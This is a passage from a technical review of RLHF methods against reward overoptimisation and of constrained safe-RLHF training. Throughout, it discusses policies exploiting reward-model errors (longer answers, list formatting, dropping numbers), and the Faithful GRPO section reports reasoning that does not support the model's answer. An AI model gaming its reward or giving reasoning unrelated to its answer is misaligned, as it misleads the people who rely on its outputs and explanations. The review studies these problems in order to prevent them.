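The constrained method was ξ-PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues had tested only with simple automatic rewards. It held the learned reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. The average learned reward can stay the same while the responses change. With a single reward, the constrained problem has one best policy, so a run that had settled there should have had a steady gold reward. The drift suggests this run had not settled. The researchers had also replaced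 the tanh limit on the multiplier with simple clipping, because tanh made the multiplier respond too slowly in their short runs.

Another test had no gold model. It used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, and GPT-4o compared responses in place of human judges. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
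|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The proxy reward rose throughout for all three methods, but only BSPO kept improving in GPT-4o's judgement. The test didn't include PPO with a KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so it doesn't show how much BSPO would improve on standard practice.

BSPO was not very sensitive to its settings. Values from −10 to −25 for unsupported tokens gave similar results, as did thresholds from one in a million to one in 10,000. Learning was slower with thresholds of one in 1,000 and one in 10 million. The higher threshold probably penalised some acceptable tokens, and the lower one probably missed some unfamiliar ones. The method may work poorly on prompts unlike those in the reward data, since the data may not support any response to them.

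It is unclear whether the penalty has to be in the critic, because the other methods differ from BSPO both in how they detect unreliable scores and in where they apply the penalty. A cleaner comparison would subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every unsupported token and leave the critic unchanged.

### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Earlier methods tried to prevent overoptimisation by changing the reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They reasoned that the models would probably disagree about responses that exploited a mistake in just one of them. They tried combining the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

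Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while four give another response 1 and the fifth gives it 8. The second response has the higher mean, 2.4, so an actor trained on the mean would learn to exploit the fifth model. Taking the lowest score gives the second response 1, and subtracting a tenth of the variance, 7.84, from the mean gives it about 1.6. Both are below the 2 that the first response receives under either method.

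Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter actor, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. The two cautious methods prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. With PPO, they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

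Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic because they suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would share its mistakes. To test this, they pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they gave different scores to the responses that optimisation produced, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

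This extra variety helped. In best-of-n sampling, summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, on average. The figure was 87.3% with five reward models that shared the same pretraining and 90% with five that had different pretraining. But pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and some exploits worked on all of them. When the actor was trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the actor was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy.

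Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles detect uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same way. BSPO might detect some of these cases because it measures familiarity directly. But it would probably not stop the growth in lists. If 8% of the training responses are lists, the tokens that start one are well above BSPO's threshold, so the actor could use them every time without a penalty.

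Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on ensembles in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As more independently drawn reward models are averaged, the best policy for the average approaches the best policy for their common expected score. The difference in gold reward between these two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If each model has an independent error of 1 and all share a bias of 0.5, averaging 100 models cuts the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

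The theorem's constant can also be enormous when the KL penalty is weak. In the worst case it contains exp(2r/β), where r is the largest possible reward. With r = 5 and β = 0.1, this factor is exp(100), so the bound is useless for an ensemble of any practical size.

### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

An ensemble also has to keep several reward models in memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, needed only one. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features, e, by a list of weights, φ, to produce the score. Zhang and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of that score as

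U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

where b sets how cautious the method is, and M is the sum of eeᵀ over the training responses plus a small constant on the diagonal. M records how often the training data contained each combination of features. If 10,000 training responses pointed in one direction and only 24 in another, with a constant of 1, the uncertainty would be about 0.01b in the first direction and 0.2b in the second.

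Their method, AdvPO, assumes the worst plausible weights for the actor's responses as a whole. Let g be the average features of the actor's responses minus those of a set of acceptable reference responses. The actor then maximises

φ · g − b √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

along with the usual KL penalty. The first term is its average lead over the reference responses, and the second is the most that wrong weights could have inflated that lead.

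AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalising every response separately. Suppose two responses differ from the reference average by equal amounts in opposite directions. If an error in the weights makes one response's reward too high, it makes the other's too low by the same amount. The errors cancel in the average, so AdvPO applies no penalty. Separate penalties would lower both rewards, as if the weights could be wrong in two opposite ways at once.

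Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on human preferences and used GPT-4 and human labellers to compare the results. The table gives AdvPO's win, tie and loss percentages.

| Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
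| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO's lead over PPO on summaries shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses the reference responses. Much of the lead therefore seems to come from comparing with good summaries rather than from the uncertainty estimate.

The uncertainty estimate relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks and takes the reward model's features as given. If those features make an unusual response look like an ordinary one, the estimated uncertainty will be low. Eisenstein and colleagues make this objection to calculated uncertainty in general, because it accounts for the uncertainty from having a limited number of preference pairs but not for flaws inherited from pretraining. BSPO's estimate of support also comes from a pretrained model, so it has a similar weakness.

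### Can caution make exploitation worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that caution early in training can backfire later. They first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model or a critic. Each version used a different value of β, the setting that controls how closely DPO keeps a policy to its reference model. They then trained each version on school mathematics without a critic, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. Accuracy on the problems served as the true reward.

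To measure exploitation, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their starting values and added up the gap wherever the proxy was higher. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They suggest that strong caution narrows the responses to a range where the reward models disagree more and are easier to exploit.

The evidence is weak. Three totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. The gap was negative for most of training, which by the paper's definition means the proxy was not ahead. In the low-β run, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because one starting value was close to zero, so the totals are hard to compare.

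The proposed explanation also has problems. The three versions had almost the same entropy (a measure of how varied their token choices were), about 0.81 to 0.82. The paper states that a higher β lowers entropy, but the result derived in its appendix is that entropy rises with β.

Even if the result held up, it would not apply directly to BSPO. Sahoo and colleagues applied DPO's constraint, which kept the policy near a reference model, before they used the reward models. BSPO's critic penalises departures from the reward model's training data while the actor is learning from that reward.

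In a more relevant measurement, the most cautious version produced responses slightly closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models' scores for them differed more from one another. BSPO assumes that a reward model is more reliable on familiar responses, so this pattern would be a problem if it were common. But these reward models were trained on general chat and were scoring mathematics, where the prompts themselves were unfamiliar, and the BSPO paper already predicts difficulty in that case. Running BSPO from several DPO starting points, with the same KL penalty for each, would test the concern directly.

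## Why do the constraints themselves make training unstable?

In constrained training, the actor and the Lagrange multiplier react to each other. If the actor's responses are too harmful, the multiplier rises and the responses become less harmful, but the multiplier keeps rising until average harm drops below the limit. By then it is higher than necessary, and the actor becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls too far, and the actor's responses become harmful again. The multipliers and rewards in Moskovitz and colleagues' All-PPO runs swung widely in this way.

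### A game that spirals outwards

The smallest example of this behaviour is the game

L(x, y) = xy

Here x stands for the policy, which tries to raise L, and y for the multiplier, which tries to lower it. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0. The gradient with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x. If both players take steps of 0.1 at the same time, then

new x = x + 0.1y  and  new y = y − 0.1x

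and the squared distance from the solution becomes

(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01 (x² + y²)

The distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5%, at every step. After 1,000 steps, it is about 145 times its starting value. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. If each update of y uses the new x, the pair circles the solution without getting steadily closer or further away.

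*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* uses a more general version of this game to argue that ordinary constrained training may never settle. Unlike the game, RLHF has the advantage of a KL penalty that pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Subtracting a similar penalty, (β/2)x², from L changes the long-run growth factor of the squared distance from 1 + α² to 1 + α² − αβ, where α is the step size and β is less than 2. The spiral turns inwards if α is smaller than β, so the same problem can be stable with small steps and unstable with large ones.

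The paper's toy problem shows this. The policy chooses between two responses. Only one earns a reward, and the constraint allows that response at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model, with a multiplier of 1. With β at 0.05 and steps of 0.6, ordinary updates moved away from this solution. A calculation like the one above suggests that they would have converged with steps below about 0.24, at least if they had started near the solution.

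### Why the average is not enough

Many theorems about these methods apply to the average of all the policies and multipliers from training. In the game, with steps of 0.01, the pair is 1.65 times as far from the solution after 10,000 steps as at the start. But the average of all the pairs is at most 3% as far from the solution as the starting pair, because positions on opposite sides of the solution cancel out.

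The theorems are about an average policy, but developers deploy the last model. To use the average policy, they would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each prompt. Even then, the average could satisfy a harm limit while half of the versions exceeded it.

Averaging the weights of the versions doesn't necessarily average their behaviour. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another will triple the input with weights of either 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. With the averaged weights, 2 and 2, it quadruples the input. Averaging the weights of similar checkpoints can work in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee it, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) rules it out for large models.

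### Looking one step ahead

Optimistic primal-dual methods make each player respond to where the other is heading. (The policy is the "primal" variable and the multiplier the "dual" one.) In the simplest version, each update replaces the current gradient, gₜ, with

2gₜ − gₜ₋₁

which is a forecast of the next gradient, assuming that it changes as much as it did last time. If the constraint violation falls from 1.0 to 0.6, the multiplier responds as if it were already 0.2. It therefore slows down before the actor reaches the limit. In the game with steps of 0.1, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 0.5% a step, to less than 1% of its starting value after 1,000 steps.

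The version in the paper keeps an actual and a predicted copy of both the policy and the multiplier. In each round, it

1. predicts the next policy, using the last predicted multiplier
2. predicts the next multiplier, using the constraint rewards of the last predicted policy
3. returns to the actual policy and updates it using the new predicted multiplier
4. updates the actual multiplier using the new predicted policy.

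The paper proves last-iterate convergence, meaning that the latest policy itself approaches the solution. If π* and μ* are the best policy and multiplier, and π̂ₜ and μ̂ₜ are the actual ones in round t, then

KL(π* ‖ π̂ₜ) + ‖μ* − μ̂ₜ‖² ≤ C ρ^(t−1)

where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The theorem requires suitable step sizes and makes three assumptions: some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also treats the policy as an arbitrary probability distribution and solves each update exactly, which is impossible with a neural network.

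A second result covers policies represented by a neural network and allows a small error in every update. It assumes that the network can represent a policy that satisfies the constraints with some margin, and that small changes in its parameters cause only small changes in its log-probabilities. Training then gets close to the solution but may not reach it. The remaining error can be up to 2/(1 − ρ) times a term that depends on the error per update, and this factor is 2,000 if ρ is 0.999. The term also depends on the minimum probability of a response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of the error for a language model.

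The language-model experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, both trained on human labels. The researchers deliberately chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe. On test prompts, the optimistic version did better on both reward and safety, but the scores came from the same two models used in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the optimistic version would still be better if the ordinary one used smaller steps.

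The experiment also tested only part of what the theorem covers, since as the paper describes it, only the multiplier used the forecast gradient, while the actor learned by PPO. In the game with steps of 0.1, forecasting for y alone cuts the growth over 1,000 steps from 145-fold to about 5%, but the pair still doesn't converge. In RLHF, the KL penalty may supply the missing damping.

The paper also describes two ways to avoid training the policy while the multiplier keeps changing. Multi-shot methods train the policy almost to completion before each change in the multiplier, which takes a lot of computation. One-shot methods use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to find the multiplier in advance, but a trained network may not match the policy in the formula.

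### A penalty that switches off

Pandit and colleagues remove the multiplier's updates altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

J(π) − ν max( C(π) − d, 0 )

where J(π) is the expected reward, C(π) the expected harm score, d the limit and ν (nu) a fixed weight. The penalty applies only while the average harm score is above the limit.

In the toy problem with two responses, an ordinary weighted sum of reward and harm with a weight of 2 would make the best policy almost never give the rewarded response, although the constraint allows it 30% of the time. With the switched penalty, the best policy gives it exactly 30% of the time for any weight above 1, so the weight does not have to be exact. If the weight is too small, however, the constraint fails badly. At 0.5, the best policy would give the rewarded response more than 99.9% of the time.

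Pandit and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalised score earns at least as much reward as any policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if

ν ≥ R_max / ε

where R_max is the largest possible reward. If rewards can't be negative, a policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would score less than R_max − νε, which is at most zero. A policy within the limit scores at least zero, so it would be better. With rewards from 0 to 5 and an ε of 0.1, ν has to be at least 50. The theorem also allows rewards as low as −R_max, but the proof then needs twice the weight.

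Like the limit in Safe RLHF, the guarantee covers only the average harm score. It also leaves out the KL penalty used in training and applies to the best possible policy, which training may not find. The switch can also cause swings. In the toy problem, with a weight of 30 and a step size of 0.01 applied directly to the probability, each update would raise the probability of the rewarded response by about 1 percentage point when harm is below the limit and cut it by about 29 points when harm is above it. Smaller steps would shrink these swings. Because the penalty depends only on current harm, it can't build up as a multiplier does.

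Pandit and colleagues still had to choose the weight by experiment. With a weight of 30, all the responses they plotted had harm scores in the safe range, but many had low helpfulness scores. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training, remained unsafe by the same measure.

CS-RLHF also changes the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, without ranking them. They then tested each change separately, with people judging the trained models' responses:

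| Cost model | Training method | Safe (%) | Safe and helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 64.0 | 59.2 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 75.3 | 65.6 |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6 | 90.3 |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with the old cost model and 18.3 with the new one. Changing the cost model made a larger difference with either training method. These results were measured after training, so they don't show whether the penalty made training steadier. The test prompts also came from the collection that Pandit and colleagues built for their own cost model. On a broader set of 1,172 prompts, people preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF by a smaller margin, with win rates of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half a win.

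Pandit and colleagues attribute the old cost model's weakness to its rankings, which can push a safe response's score above zero, into the unsafe range, because it is slightly worse than another safe response. Their example assumes two ranking terms for every safety label, but in the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, every ranking comes with a label for each response. With that ratio, the safe response in the example would score −0.45, which is still on the safe side. The measured errors are better evidence than the example. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's test data, the old model marked 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, while a classifier trained on the same data as the old model marked only 22.

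A cost model with a badly placed zero can also destabilise a multiplier. If it marks nearly everything as harmful, the actor may be unable to satisfy the limit, and the multiplier will keep rising. Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible constraint can stall progress on all the others.

### When one multiplier changes every weight

Critic-free training adds another source of instability. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and if those rewards already include the cost, the divisor depends on the cost's multiplier. Girgis and colleagues show that changing one multiplier then changes the weight of every term.

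Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 within a group, the cost has one of 0.5, and the two are independent. With a multiplier of μ, the combined score has a standard deviation of

√( 0.1² + μ² × 0.5² )

When μ is 0, the divisor is 0.1, so a one-point difference in task reward changes the advantage by 10. When μ is 1, the divisor is about 0.51, so the same difference changes the advantage by only about 2. The alternative is to standardise the two scores separately and then combine them. The table compares the resulting weights on one point of task reward and one point of cost.

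| μ | Task, combined first | Cost, combined first | Task, standardised first | Cost, standardised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 10 | 10 |

If the program combines the scores first, raising μ from 1 to 5 adds almost nothing to the pressure against the cost and mainly reduces the weight of the task. If task reward and cost tend to rise together, raising μ can even increase the task's weight. With a correlation of 0.8, for example, raising μ from 0 to 0.16 increases that weight from 10 to about 17.

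Combining the two scores first keeps the intended ratio between them within a single group, but the distortion appears when training adds up the updates from many prompts. In a group where no response incurs a cost, the task keeps its full weight of 10 whatever the multiplier is. Raising the multiplier therefore shifts learning about the task towards prompts where the constraint makes no difference.

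Standardising first makes each multiplier's effect more predictable, but some coupling can remain. For example, Girgis and colleagues' weights add up to 1, so raising one still lowers the others.

### Results on driving and school mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first tested the two orders in a small grid game with no language model. The player had to reach a goal while keeping its steps onto lava and its time with a nearly empty battery to 1% each. When the program combined the scores first, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there. When it standardised first, the player used the 1% allowance to reach the goal, and results varied less across five runs.

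In their second test, they trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan car journeys in a simulator. The constraints were to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The third test used school mathematics problems, with a reward for short answers and constraints on correctness and format. Both tests had rewards that a program could check. The table gives the overall driving score out of 100 and the percentage of correct mathematics answers.

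| Method | Driving, real scenes | Driving, synthetic scenes | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 3B | Mathematics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 74.3 | 43.6 | 64.0 | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 77.4 | 51.6 | 71.2 | 80.2 | 88.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 73.7 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 64.2 | 89.1 |

Standardising first was better in every column, but it did not ensure that the models met their limits on new examples. The driving model stayed on the road in 92.8% of real scenes, short of its 99% target. In mathematics, the correctness targets were 75%, 90% and 95% for the three model sizes. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met these targets in training, but on test problems even the better version of GRPO fell short by 4 to 10 percentage points.

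### Reasoning that matches the answer

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) applied separate standardisation to questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Ordinary GRPO, rewarded for correct and properly formatted answers, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.7% to about 65%. But it also raised the share of responses whose reasoning did not support the final answer from 7.4% to 26.1%, including one that argued that the answer was a lamp and then answered "box".

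The method sets minimums for three averages. At least 95% of correct answers must follow from the reasoning, and at least 95% of the statements about the image must be accurate, both according to an AI judge. The boxes the model draws around objects must overlap well enough with the true ones. The first two constraints count only responses with correct answers, because otherwise the model could satisfy them with consistent but wrong responses.

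The table shows average accuracy on seven tests of spatial reasoning and the share of responses with inconsistent reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, answer and format only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| GRPO, consistency and box scores added to the reward | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Faithful GRPO, fixed multipliers | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Faithful GRPO, adjusted multipliers | 67.2 | 1.7 |

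The evaluation used a different judge, GPT-5.4, from the one used in training, so the model had not merely learned to satisfy the training judge. However, most of the improvement came without adjusting the multipliers. Fixed multipliers of 1 almost eliminated inconsistent reasoning, and adjusting them added only 0.8 points of accuracy. That gain could be due to chance, since the tests had about 6,300 questions in total and one of them had only 150.

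Kancheti and colleagues standardise the combined advantage again before the update, which restores some of the coupling. If the advantages for the task and one constraint are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, raising the multiplier from 0 to 1 reduces the task's weight by about 29%, compared with 80% in the earlier example.

### One critic per constraint, or enough responses per group

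With or without a critic, adjusting a multiplier requires an estimate of how often the actor breaks the constraint. A batch average is enough, but it is noisy when violations are rare. If the true rate is 1%, a batch of 512 responses contains about five violations, and the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

The two approaches differ in how they assign credit for each constraint. An actor-critic method needs a separate value estimate for each one, which Safe RLHF gets from a cost critic. In their PPO-Lagrangian driving runs, Girgis and colleagues used one value network with a small output layer for each reward and constraint, so adding a constraint would take little extra memory. They trained this network for 200 steps before they started training the actor. With a critic, one response per prompt is enough to estimate the advantage. If the critic correctly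 predicts a 2% chance of a violation, a response that breaks the rule gets a cost advantage of 0.98, and one that doesn't gets −0.02.

A critic-free method needs no value estimates, but it can learn from a constraint only when a group contains both responses that break the rule and responses that don't. At a violation rate of 2%, about 90% of groups of five and 72% of groups of sixteen contain no violation. A group would need about 148 responses to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Kancheti and colleagues suggest that separate standardisation solves the problem of identical scores cancelling out, but in a group with no violations the constraint's advantages are still zero, whatever the multiplier.

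Girgis and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle which approach is better. PPO-Lagrangian, which used critics, did much worse than Constrained GRPO on mathematics with the two smaller models and about equally well with the largest. In driving, PPO-Lagrangian did worse overall on real scenes but avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of them, compared with 95.7% for the better version of GRPO. Its driving critic used a λ of 0.95 and a discount of 0.99, so credit for early tokens depended heavily on the critic's predictions. Repairs like those in VAPO or BPCO might improve PPO-Lagrangian's results.
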